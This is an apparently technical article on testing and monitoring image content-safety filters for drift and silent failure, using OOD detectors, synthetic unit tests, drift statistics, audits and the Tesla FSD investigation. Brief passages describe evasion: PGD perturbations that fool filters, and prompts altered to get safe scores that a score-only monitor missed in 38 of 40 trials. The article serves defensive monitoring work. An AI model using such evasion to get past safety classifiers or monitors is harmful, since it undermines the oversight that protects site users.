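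Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a separate monitor to predict when the detector YOLOv8 would miss people in photographs. They labeled an image "unsafe" if YOLOv8 missed at least one person. Their monitor, KGFP, compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a network that learned general visual features without labels. It converts each set of features into a vector of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two vectors. Training makes the angle small when the detector finds everyone and large when it misses someone.

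On 2,693 ordinary test photographs, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people. With KGFP's threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the images KGFP accepted. KGFP does not improve the detector, so this gain comes entirely from withholding images. Three OOD methods raised the figure only to 65.1% to 65.5%. Their AUROC for separating safe from unsafe images was 0.525 to 0.543, compared with 0.929 for KGFP.

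KGFP had an advantage in this comparison because, unlike the OOD methods, it was trained on examples of the detector's misses. A simpler monitor trained on the same examples, but using only DINO's features, reached 69.1%, so access to the detector's own features seems to matter too.

KGFP helped much less on unfamiliar images. Zimmermann and colleagues tested it at the same threshold on cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and pictures taken in bad weather. The average share of people found rose from 29.1% without a monitor to 34.2% among accepted images. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both ordinary and unfamiliar images, but the results support that figure only for ordinary ones.

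Performance also varied by type of image. The share of people detected rose from 66.1% to 71.4% in bad weather, but only from 9.5% to 11.9% on tattoos. On sketches, it reached 34.1% with the OOD method ViM and 29.5% with KGFP, so the detector still missed about two thirds of the people in the sketches ViM accepted. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that OOD methods become more useful when a change in style is extreme enough to cause many of the misses itself.

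## Testing a gate before it is used

Detectors and confidence scores work well with some networks and kinds of image and badly with others, so developers can't predict from published benchmarks how their own gate will behave. They can learn much of this before release by altering labeled images in small steps and recording what the gate does at each step. They first need to know the gate's constant, so that they can recognize drift toward it.

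### Measuring the gate's constant

Developers can calculate the OCS from the training labels and loss weights, but a trained network may produce a different output. Two measurements estimate that output more directly.

A developer can test a gate in two ways before using it. One is to send black, white, gray and random-noise images through the whole system, including file decoding and resizing, and record the logit difference d for each. The other is to replace the signal in a late layer with zero, as Kang and colleagues did, so that only the biases determine the output.

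Suppose the upload filter gives p = 0.05 with zeroed features and between 0.04 and 0.07 on blank and noise images. These results agree with its base rate of 0.05. If noise images gave 0.6 instead, the noise would probably be activating features that count toward "unsafe", and no single constant would describe the gate's output on these inputs.

Zeroing is less informative for some gates built on CLIP, such as Q16 and Stable Diffusion's filter, and blank and noise images test these two better. According to Qu and colleagues, Q16 compares an image's CLIP features with two learned text vectors, one for each class. If it multiplies the vectors, zero features match both classes equally well, and the result is 0.5 regardless of the training labels. Stable Diffusion's filter works from 20 sensitive concepts, such as "nude", and may have no base rate from which to calculate an OCS.

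Developers should then compare the constant with the threshold on the logit scale, where a threshold t becomes ln(t/(1 − t)). If d averages −2.94 on the blank and noise images with a standard deviation of 0.3, a threshold of 0.5, or d = 0, is almost ten standard deviations above the mean. The filter will pass almost any image whose output has drifted to the constant.

### Altering images step by step

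The main test starts with ordinary images, some unsafe and some safe, and makes each one gradually stranger.

| Alteration | Example of a series | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | A widening blur, until only patches of color remain | Removes edges and fine texture |
| Noise | Random changes of increasing size to every pixel | Adds texture, which may activate features |
| Darkness | Pixel values multiplied by 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 | Ends in a black frame |
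| Occlusion | A gray patch over 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the image | Hides part of the content and leaves the rest ordinary |
| Style | A painted version that departs further and further from the photograph | Changes the appearance but keeps the content |

Testing with a single alteration isn't enough, because different alterations can have opposite effects. Blur moved the predictions of Kang and colleagues' age estimators toward the OCS, while impulse noise moved them away. Grading the alterations also gives developers a scale they control, unlike the OOD score, which stops rising once a classifier can fully separate the two sets of images.

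Altering an image can change its correct label. A gray patch may cover the only unsafe part of a picture, or an image generator may remove it. For their style test, Qu and colleagues made 360 altered versions of 40 unsafe photographs, using six strengths of an oil-painting effect and three grid sizes. They then checked by hand whether the content had survived, and kept only 17 photographs and their 153 versions.

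People should therefore label the altered images without seeing the originals. Their labels also show the level of alteration at which an image becomes unreadable. A sound gate should keep blocking the unsafe images up to that level. Beyond it, safe and unsafe images look alike, so no gate can classify them all correctly, and the system should flag them.

### Reading the plots

At each level of each alteration, developers should plot five quantities:

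- the mean of d
- its spread
- its average distance from the gate's constant
- the share of unsafe images that the gate passes
- the share of those passed images that a detector or low-confidence rule flags

They should plot the first three separately for safe and unsafe images, because a change in the mix of labels could otherwise look like drift. Using d instead of p keeps very confident outputs from being rounded to exactly 0 or 1.

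The table shows how these quantities might look for the upload filter, with a constant of −2.94 and a threshold of 0. The numbers are invented, and the pass rates assume that d follows a normal distribution. The last three columns show three possible results when images are heavily darkened but still readable.

| | Unaltered images | Drift | Confident error | Sound behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
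| Mean d, unsafe images | 3.0 | −2.9 | −6.0 | 2.0 |
| Standard deviation of d, unsafe images | 1.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Average distance from the constant, unsafe images | 5.9 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| Mean d, safe images | −6.0 | −3.0 | −7.0 | −5.5 |
| Unsafe images passed | 2% | 100% | 99% | 11% |
| Share of those flagged | 50% | 4% | 3% | 80% |
| Unsafe images passed without a flag | 1% | 96% | 96% | 2% |

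Drift and confident error produce almost the same pass rate, but they look different in the other plots. Under drift, the safe and unsafe images converge on the constant and the spread nearly disappears, whereas under confident error the unsafe images move past the constant and stay spread out.

Lowering the threshold to p = 0.03 would block nearly all of the drifted unsafe images but only about 16% of the confident errors. To fix the confident errors, the developers would probably need to train the filter on dark images.

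The standard deviation of d also shows whether every image has drifted part of the way or some have drifted completely. If d averages 0.03 with a standard deviation near 0, the filter still blocks all the unsafe images. If d is 3 for half of them and −2.94 for the other half, the average is still 0.03, but the standard deviation is about 3 and the filter passes half of them.

Sometimes the spread shrinks while the distance from the constant stays large. This means the gate is giving all the images nearly the same output, but that output differs from the constant the developers measured. They should compare this output with the threshold too, since that comparison determines whether the gate passes the images.

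### Checking the test images

Mistakes in a test set can look like mistakes by the system being tested. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) reports many such mistakes in the sets used to test OOD detectors for ImageNet. An image belongs in one of these sets only if it shows nothing from ImageNet's thousand classes, even in the background.

Researchers inspected 400 random images from each set and left out unclear cases. Known classes appeared in 59.5% of the images from Places, a collection of scenes, and 57.0% of those from Species, a collection of wildlife photographs. They also appeared in 25.6% of the images from the textures collection, one of the three standard far-OOD sets for ImageNet. The other two had much lower rates, 2.5% for iNaturalist plants and 4.9% for OpenImage-O.

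Some source categories overlapped with ImageNet's. For example, Places has a category for hayfields, and hay is an ImageNet class. Other images happened to include an object from an ImageNet class, such as a plane in a picture of the sky.

These mistakes can make a better network look worse. One picture showed a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, in front of oranges, which are. A vision transformer confidently recognized the oranges, and the test counted this as a failure to detect an out-of-distribution image. A ResNet-50 labeled the picture a squirrel monkey with low confidence, which counted as a success. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent misses on Species contained known objects.

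Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement called NINCO, for "No ImageNet Class Objects", with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected every image themselves, with a network's five most likely ImageNet classes displayed as a reminder. They removed ambiguous images and any in which an object from an ImageNet class was even partly visible.

Sorting the images into classes also revealed failures that the average doesn't show. The best combination tested, Mahalanobis distance on a pretrained vision transformer, missed 27.5% of the images on average across classes. It missed 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the network often confused with sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which the network confused with bagels.

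The labels used to test a gate also need to be checked. If 20% of the "unsafe" images in a test set are harmless, a perfect gate will appear to pass 20% of unsafe images.

### Synthetic unit tests

Bitterwolf and colleagues also made 17 sets of simple synthetic images, which they call OOD unit tests, after the checks that programmers run on parts of a program. The sets include black, white and gray frames, random single colors, stripes, blobs and several kinds of noise. Each set contains 400 images in the sizes and file formats of ordinary ImageNet pictures. The researchers suggest that a detector should fail a test if it misses more than 10% of the images, and that developers should report the number of failed tests separately from the average on natural photographs.

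Many detectors failed tests that look easy. The table gives the percentage of images that detectors missed on two networks, both pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet.

| Network | Detector | Black | White | Shades of gray | Random single colors | Horizontal stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | Plain confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Vision transformer | ViM | 0 | 100 | 46 | 0.5 | 0 |
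| Vision transformer | Mahalanobis distance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt | Plain confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.5 |
| ConvNeXt | ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt | Mahalanobis distance | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.8 | 0 |

ViM and Mahalanobis distance each failed more than one unit test on at least 21 of the 26 networks, although both did well on natural photographs with some of those networks. Blank frames are also realistic inputs, because a broken camera or a covered lens can produce them.

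Plain confidence detected all the blank frames in the table, but it may not do so in a gate, because drifted outputs have much lower confidence with a thousand classes than with two. Developers should therefore run the unit tests on the complete gate, with its own labels, threshold and detector.

### Content filters on generated images

AI-generated images are a practical test of whether a filter works beyond its training data. In *UnsafeBench*, several filters were worse at recognizing sexual content in generated images than in real photographs, but the gap varies widely between categories. The table gives F1 scores for Q16 and for GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that answers questions about images.

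| Category | Q16, real | Q16, generated | GPT-4V, real | GPT-4V, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.641 | 0.336 | 0.556 | 0.254 |
| Violence | 0.693 | 0.612 | 0.774 | 0.712 |
| Shocking content | 0.630 | 0.836 | 0.724 | 0.875 |

Both filters did much worse on generated hate images and better on generated shocking ones, so generated images aren't harder to classify in general. Part of the difference may come from the share of unsafe images, which was about 44% among the benchmark's generated images and 36% among its real ones. A larger unsafe share tends to raise F1 even if the filter's error rates stay the same.

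F1 can also mislead developers about safety, so they need to see separately how often a classifier passes unsafe images and how often it flags safe ones. On hate images from both sources together, Q16 had an F1 of 0.533 and GPT-4V had 0.423. But Q16 passed 30.6% of the hateful images, while GPT-4V passed 14.4%. GPT-4V's F1 was lower because it wrongly flagged 42.5% of the safe images, compared with 16.6% for Q16.

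Good results on familiar images can also make developers overconfident. Qu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on CLIP features, a common design for a gate. The classifiers scored 0.859 on held-out images from *UnsafeBench* but averaged 0.752 on five outside collections. On one of these, a set of photographs labeled as morally positive or negative, they scored 0.365. Some of that drop probably comes from the collection's different labeling rules, but a developer who tested only on the held-out images would have missed it entirely.

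#### Newer tests

Studies from 2026 add evidence about generated images but don't repeat the comparison with real photographs using human labels. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), people labeled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe. Stable Diffusion's filter agreed with their labels on 59.0% of the images, a classifier called Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5%, and a moderation API on 89.2%. These agreement rates don't show what share of unsafe images each filter would let through.

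*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested ShieldGemma, OpenAI's moderation API and Amazon Rekognition on 1,500 generated images. Most of the images the systems flagged were unsafe (high precision), but they missed many unsafe images (low recall). They did especially badly on stereotypes and hate speech.

Some of those misses may reflect a strict definition, because Giakoumoglou and colleagues counted even mildly harmful images as unsafe. Of the images they generated from sexually explicit prompts, 47.6% counted as sexually unsafe, and about a fifth of those were only mild. A site with looser rules might be right to pass the mild ones. Their annotators also agreed less on hate speech (0.61) than on violence (0.85), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

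Filters can also disagree sharply with one another. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran the safety classifier LlavaGuard on 7.94 million generated images, and it flagged 1.2% of them. When they added three other classifiers, at least one of the four flagged 14.7% of the images. A gate's output can therefore depend heavily on the choice of filter, though without human labels these figures don't show which classifiers were right.

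### How many images a test needs

Suppose a gate correctly blocks all 300 unsafe images in a test. If its true miss rate is m, meaning that it passes a share m of all such images, the chance of this perfect result in 300 independent trials is (1 − m)^300. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

A miss rate of about 1% is therefore compatible with the result at 95% confidence. At a site that receives 500 unsafe images in unfamiliar formats a day, that rate means about five misses a day. With n trials and no misses, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 images without a miss. A single miss in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

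The trials must be independent, and altered copies of one photograph are not. If a classifier had judged all 153 of Qu and colleagues' altered images correctly, treating them as independent would give an upper limit of 1.9% on its error rate. But the images came from only 17 photographs, and 17 independent trials give a limit of 16%. 400 black frames that differ only in size amount to little more than one trial. Each detector in the unit-test table missed either all of the black frames or none.

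Testing many conditions also produces some perfect results by luck. Five alterations at five levels each make 25 conditions. If the true miss rate were 1% in every one, about one of the 25 tests would still show no misses in 300 images. Developers also need to set the threshold using other images before the final test. Otherwise they may choose one that happens to suit the test set.

### Shifts outside the test

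The 1% limit applies only to images like those the developers sampled. Perfect results on blurred and darkened photographs, however many, don't limit the miss rate on thermal-camera images. Developers can't draw a random sample of every kind of image that people might upload, and Bitterwolf and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in choosing NINCO's classes.

A gap in test coverage can exist even within a category that the test seems to cover. ViM on the pretrained ConvNeXt missed only 0.5% of random single-color images but every black one. A random choice among millions of colors will almost never produce black, so a developer who tested only random colors would have concluded that the detector handled blank frames well.

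Random tests also reveal little about images designed to get past a gate. Qu and colleagues took images that their five conventional classifiers had judged correctly and changed each pixel value by at most 0.01. The classifiers still judged at least 99.9% of the images correctly when the changes were random noise, but at most 0.3% when the changes came from PGD, a method that calculates the changes most likely to mislead a classifier. PGD needs access to the classifier's internal calculations, which an ordinary uploader doesn't have, but an uploader can still try one unusual format after another until an image gets through.

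## Monitoring a gate in use

Tests before release cover only the kinds of images developers thought to include, so a site's operators also have to monitor the gate while it runs. The argument's fifth premise holds if this monitoring misses the drift or detects it too late to matter.

### Why labels arrive late

The upload filter decides in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows whether it was right until a person looks at the image. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) notes that a classifier whose accuracy has fallen from 95% to 80% gives no error signal until labels arrive, and that periodic checks may not find the problem for days or weeks.

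The early labels are also one-sided, because appeals come only from people whose pictures the site blocked. If drift makes the filter pass pictures it would once have blocked, appeals may fall, and operators who judge the filter by the number of appeals will think it has improved.

Operators can watch four quantities without any labels.

| Quantity | Likely change if images drift to a pass | What it can miss |
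|---|---|---|
| Block rate | Falls slightly | Drift in a small share of traffic, or drift that coincides with a rise in ordinary unsafe uploads |
| Distribution of scores (p or d) | A cluster forms near the gate's constant | Confident errors with the same scores as ordinary safe photographs |
| Feature norms, ‖φ‖ | Fall if the features shrink | Features of normal length in an unfamiliar direction |
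| Distribution of features, φ | A new group of vectors appears | Unfamiliar images whose features resemble familiar ones |

### How slowly the block rate reveals drift

Suppose the upload filter normally blocks 5% of uploads. Now suppose 10% of its traffic, with the usual mix of safe and unsafe images, drifts so that the filter passes all of it. The filter still blocks 5% of the other 90%, so the overall block rate falls to 4.5%.

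The number of decisions needed to detect a fall from p₀ to p₁ is approximately

n = (1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₀ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% (the significance level), and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real change at 80% (the power). With p₀ = 0.05 and p₁ = 0.045, n is about 14,500, or roughly 15,000 decisions. A site with 10,000 uploads a day would need a day and a half to collect that many, and by then it would have published about 75 unsafe images that the filter used to block.

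The number of decisions needed to detect a change grows with the inverse square of its size. If only 1% of traffic drifts, the block rate falls to 4.95%, and detecting that takes about 1.5 million decisions. The same site would need five months and publish about 750 additional unsafe images in that time.

Failure is far easier to notice when a gate fails closed than when it fails open. If the gate blocked the same 10% of traffic, the block rate would rise from 5% to 14.5%, and about 60 decisions would be enough to detect the change. A gate that fails open changes only a few decisions, because most of the unfamiliar uploads it passes are harmless and would have passed anyway.

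These figures are optimistic because they assume that the operators know the normal block rate exactly and that it never changes for reasons unrelated to a failure. Comparing two periods of equal length would take about 28,000 decisions in each. If the block rate ordinarily moves between 4% and 6% with holidays and news events, a fall to 4.5% is unremarkable however many decisions the operators count.

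### Why a cluster of scores may appear sooner

The block rate reduces each score to one of two outcomes. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic uses the whole distribution of scores:

D = max over s of |F_now(s) − F_ref(s)|

Here F_now(s) is the share of recent uploads with a score of at most s, and F_ref(s) is the same share in a reference period. D is the largest gap between the two shares at any score, so it responds to a change anywhere in the distribution.

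Suppose the filter separates ordinary photographs well, with the scores in the table, and gives all the drifted images scores between 0.03 and 0.08, around the constant of 0.05.

| Score | Ordinary traffic | After 10% of traffic drifts |
|---|---|---|
| p below 0.03 | 94% | 84.6% |
| p from 0.03 to 0.08 | 1% | 10.9% |
| p of 0.5 or more | 5% | 4.5% |

The largest gap, D = 0.094, is just below p = 0.03, while the block rate changes by only 0.005. If the reference distribution is known accurately, D exceeds 1.36/√n by chance about 5% of the time, so a KS test would detect this drift with roughly 300 uploads.

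Operators who have measured the gate's constant before release can detect drift with fewer uploads by counting scores in the band around it than by tracking the block rate. In 50 uploads, they would expect 0.5 scores in the band under normal conditions and 5.5 under drift. An alarm set at three or more would sound in 1.4% of normal batches of 50 and in 92% of batches with drift. If only 1% of traffic drifted, operators would need about 1,000 uploads to detect it by counting, compared with 1.5 million using the block rate.

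The advantage depends on the cluster being tight and on few ordinary images scoring in the same band. Partly drifted images would be spread over many scores, and a filter that is often unsure about ordinary photographs would already give many of them scores near 0.05. The band would also contain none of the confident errors.

Frequent checking adds false alarms. If operators run a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on separate data every day for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. They therefore need a stricter threshold than they would for a single test.

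### Comparing features

Scores leave out whatever the final layer has discarded. Operators can instead compare the feature vectors of recent uploads with those of reference images. A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y)

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

The vectors x and x′ come from two different reference images, and y and y′ from two different recent ones. The function k is close to 1 for similar vectors and close to 0 for distant ones, and σ sets what counts as distant. If all three averages are 0.6, MMD² is 0. If recent uploads form a tight group far from the reference images, the averages might be 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, so MMD² is 0.6 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.7.

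Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two groups of images, can reveal a group with unusual features even if its scores look ordinary. To judge whether an MMD value is unusually large, operators can shuffle the images between the two groups many times and recompute it each time. Feature norms take less computation to track, but in large models they are most likely to help detect blank frames.

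### What shift tests achieved in experiments

In 2018, Rabanser and colleagues compared many such tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They altered the images with noise, rotations or adversarial attacks, or removed examples of one class, and measured how often each test detected the change. The best method ran a separate KS test on the classifier's probability for each class, with a stricter threshold to account for running several tests. With 1,000 images, it detected 70% of the shifts. A test that used only the predicted labels, which is similar to monitoring the block rate, detected 46%.

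Detection was harder when only a minority of the images were altered. With 10% altered, the best method detected the change in 54% of cases with 1,000 images and 66% with 10,000. With all of them altered, the rates were 84% and 86%. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that methods for flagging individual outliers might work better when only 10% of images are unusual.

Some of the alarms detected real shifts that did not matter to the classifier. In one experiment, the new photographs showed objects from a different range of angles than the reference photographs. The test detected the change, although the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The test even detected a difference between MNIST's training and test digits, apparently because people had written the sixes slightly differently in the two sets.

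To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, the researchers trained a second classifier to distinguish old images from new ones. They then checked the original classifier on the images that looked most distinctively new. This check still required labels, but only for 0.1% to 1% of the images in the sample.

#### A recent study of safety classifiers

In a single-author study from 2026, Leong tested a KS monitor on four deployed-style safety classifiers that label prompts as harmful or harmless. These classifiers read text, so the study's numbers carry over to image gates only loosely. Leong simulated 800 streams, each with 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones, most of them harmful. The study covered five kinds of shift, including paraphrases and mixed languages. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with scores from the start of the stream.

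In 86.8% of the streams, the monitor raised its first alarm after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every shifted stream, so the failures in the other 13.2% were early or false alarms, not missed shifts.

This test was easy in that all the traffic changed at once, from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so the monitor could succeed by detecting an increase in high scores. In the upload filter's case, only a minority of the traffic changes, and the unsafe images in it get low scores. The study measured how well the monitor detected a change in scores, not how well it detected a loss of accuracy.

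Leong also simulated a small, steady share of shifted prompts. The KS monitor reached 80% detection only when at least 20% of the prompts were shifted. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) monitor, which adds up small deviations over time to reveal a weak but persistent change, reached the same rate with 4% shifted, after about 930 prompts. The simulation drew its scores from an idealised distribution and started each monitor exactly when the shift began, which real operators cannot do.

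The KS monitor's false-alarm rate also rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when harmless prompts came from several sources, including computer code, creative writing and long conversations. Setting the threshold on a sample of the mixed traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%. The CUSUM monitor raised false alarms on nearly every mixed stream in one run, but its false-alarm rate barely changed in another run of nominally the same experiment, and Leong could not reconcile the two results. A photo site faces the same risk of false alarms when a new camera app or a seasonal craze changes its harmless uploads.

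The monitor did worst against prompts that an attacker had altered to get a safe score from one of the classifiers. Most of those prompts scored about 0.01, like the harmless ones, and that classifier's own monitor missed the attack in 38 of 40 trials. Leong had only 22 of these prompts and reused them across trials, but the result would be expected from a monitor that uses only scores.

In a smaller test, an MMD monitor on the classifiers' features detected all 120 shifted streams. The test measured detection only on windows made up entirely of shifted prompts, so it provides little evidence about whether the monitor would detect a shift in a small part of the traffic. The monitor's false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 10%, depending on the classifier.

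### Estimating accuracy without labels

A drift alarm shows that something has changed but not whether the gate is making more mistakes. Several methods try to estimate accuracy from unlabeled data. One, average thresholded confidence, uses labeled validation images to set a confidence threshold so that the share of those images above it equals the classifier's accuracy on them. It then takes the share of new images above that threshold as the estimated accuracy.

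Drift toward a confident pass can make this method overestimate or underestimate accuracy. Suppose the upload filter is 98% accurate on ordinary images, and 10% of its traffic drifts to p = 0.05, where the filter passes images with a confidence of 0.95. If 30% of the drifted images are unsafe, the true accuracy is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 95.2%. With a threshold of 0.90, the method counts all the drifted decisions as correct and estimates 98.2%. With a threshold of 0.97, it counts them all as wrong and estimates 88.2%.

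Other methods compare the predictions of several models and treat agreement as a sign of accuracy. Like ensemble disagreement, this signal fails if all the models make the same wrong predictions.

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. For each dataset, they measured how closely a method's ranking of the models matched their ranking by true accuracy, from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for a reversed order. They called a method effective if it scored above 0.7.

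| Test data | Kind of shift | Effective methods, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruptions | 9 |
| NICO++ | New backgrounds | 9 |
| ImageNet-R | Artistic styles | 4 |
| iWildCam | New camera locations | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue from other hospitals | 2 |
| Waterbirds | Birds on unusual backgrounds | 1 |
| CelebA | A rare combination of sex and hair color | 0 |
| CheXpert | A patient subgroup with poor results | 1 |

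The last four rows are the benchmark's only two-class image datasets, and at most two methods were effective on each. That is discouraging for a two-class gate, but the number of classes may not be the cause, because three of the four also test a subgroup on which models are known to do badly. Average thresholded confidence scored 0.951 on CIFAR-10-C and 0.052 on CheXpert.

Yu and colleagues attribute the subgroup failures to overconfidence. In CelebA, models learned to associate blond hair with women and confidently labeled blond men as not blond. A gate could learn a similar shortcut, such as treating the look of a scanned document as a sign of safety. The benchmark also ranks many models on the same data, but a site usually has one gate and needs to know how often it is wrong, which even a good ranking would not show.

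### Auditing a sample of decisions

People can label a small random sample of the images that the gate passes. This measures mistakes directly, including the confident errors that score monitors miss. Because reviews arrive one at a time, operators need a test they can check after every review without accumulating false alarms. Leong mentions earlier work by Podkopaev and Ramdas that tracks a deployed model's error rate this way, and describes a related test that works like a series of bets.

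In an audit, the test starts with a wealth of W₀ = 1 and updates it after each reviewed image:

W_t = W_{t−1} · (1 + λ(e_t − μ₀))

Here e_t is 1 if the passed image was unsafe and 0 otherwise, μ₀ is the highest share of unsafe passes the site accepts, and λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the review. The operators raise an alarm if the wealth reaches 1/α. If the true share is no higher than μ₀, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most α, no matter how long the audit continues.

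Suppose unsafe images normally make up 0.1% of passes, and drift raises the share to 0.6%. With μ₀ = 0.001, λ = 5 and α = 0.05, each unsafe pass multiplies the wealth by about 6 and each correct pass multiplies it by 0.995. The alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 20. Two unsafe images within about the first 120 reviews would trigger it, or three within about the first 480. On average, the operators would need roughly 700 reviews to trigger the alarm, or almost 12 hours at one minute per image.

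Audits need more reviews when the failure is rare. If only 1% of traffic drifted, the share of unsafe passes would rise from 0.1% to about 0.15%. Detecting that increase would take close to 30,000 reviews, even with a bet sized for it.

Reviewers' mistakes also matter at these low rates. If reviewers wrongly mark one safe image in 200 as unsafe, the audit will show an unsafe share of about 0.6% even when the gate is working normally. A second reviewer can check each image marked unsafe, which adds little work because there are few of them.

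Operators can find drifted errors faster by also reviewing passes with scores near the constant. In the example with 10% drift, about one in 20 of these images is unsafe, compared with about one in 170 in a random sample. The random sample is still necessary to find errors with other scores.

### Checking stated requirements

Some monitors check whether a system obeys explicit rules, without comparing its data with a reference period. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tested one on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. Their main rule required the detector to keep its confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of camera frames for any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 meters ahead of the car. Software translated the rule into a program that checked the detector's output as the car drove.

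The test included 100 ordinary runs and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector failed without giving a warning in 31 of the difficult runs, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. The monitor raised no false alarms in the ordinary runs, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. In one run, glare blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor flagged the failure because a nearby person had disappeared from the output without leaving the area.

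In both missed failures, the detector confidently labeled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and no rule covered that mistake. The result of 29 out of 31 also favors the monitor, because Yang and Wang used the same requirement to count the failures and to design the monitor. Mistakes that break no written rule may be missing from both numbers.

A rule requiring steady output would do little for the upload filter, because a photograph has no earlier frame to compare it with. The site could instead require similar scores across several crops of an image, but a constant prediction would satisfy that rule, and every crop of a blank frame would score 0.05. Rules about the input would be more useful, such as holding any file that fails to decode or any picture that is almost entirely one color. These rules take little compute and are easy to test, but they protect only against problems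 that someone has thought of.

#### Standards and automatic responses

Yang and Wang derive their rules from safety goals under ISO 26262, a standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, and from the AI risks covered by ISO/PAS 8800. They turn each goal into a limit on time or magnitude that software can check. When the monitor detects a violation, the vehicle can stop, switch to a backup or slow down, depending on the application.

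*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which a convoy of automated vehicles reads speed-limit signs. A method called SafeML compares the colors in each camera image with those in the training images, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of values would have to move to match another. If the red, green or blue values differ significantly, the convoy stops relying on the sign classifier and switches to a simpler form of cruise control.

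DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, cites SafeML, but a citation doesn't make the method a requirement. SafeML's check would detect a thermal-camera image more readily than an unfamiliar weapon photographed in ordinary colors.

### The investigation of Tesla's camera monitoring

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to pay attention and intervene when necessary. When Tesla began moving to cameras alone in 2021, it added software, now in wide use, to detect when poor visibility was degrading the system's performance. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating whether that software detects the problem and alerts the driver in time.

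NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla FSD collisions in reduced visibility in October 2024. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), it upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis on March 18, 2026, which it must do before it can seek a recall. The investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail, *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026). NHTSA had reports of nine incidents that may be connected to the problem, one of them fatal, and was looking into six more crashes.

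NHTSA alleges that in the crashes it reviewed, Tesla's software either did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. It also says that in many of these crashes, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to NHTSA, Tesla's own analysis found that an update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine incidents if it had been installed at the time.

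The failures have also been hard to count. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes NHTSA as saying that limits in Tesla's internal data and labeling prevented a uniform search for crashes with the system engaged. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. A photo site would have a similar problem if its incident log didn't record whether the filter had checked an image or which version had checked it.

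These remain allegations, and the investigation was still open when NHTSA wrote to Tesla on July 2, 2026. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) refers to a "potential failure to detect and alert the driver with sufficient time to respond". The public documents don't establish whether any network's output drifted toward a constant, but they do make clear that the regulator expects an alert to leave the driver enough time to act. A monitor that needs 40 more images can work on a photo site, which can hold doubtful uploads for an hour while the monitor collects more scores, but it is too slow for a car approaching a stopped vehicle in glare.
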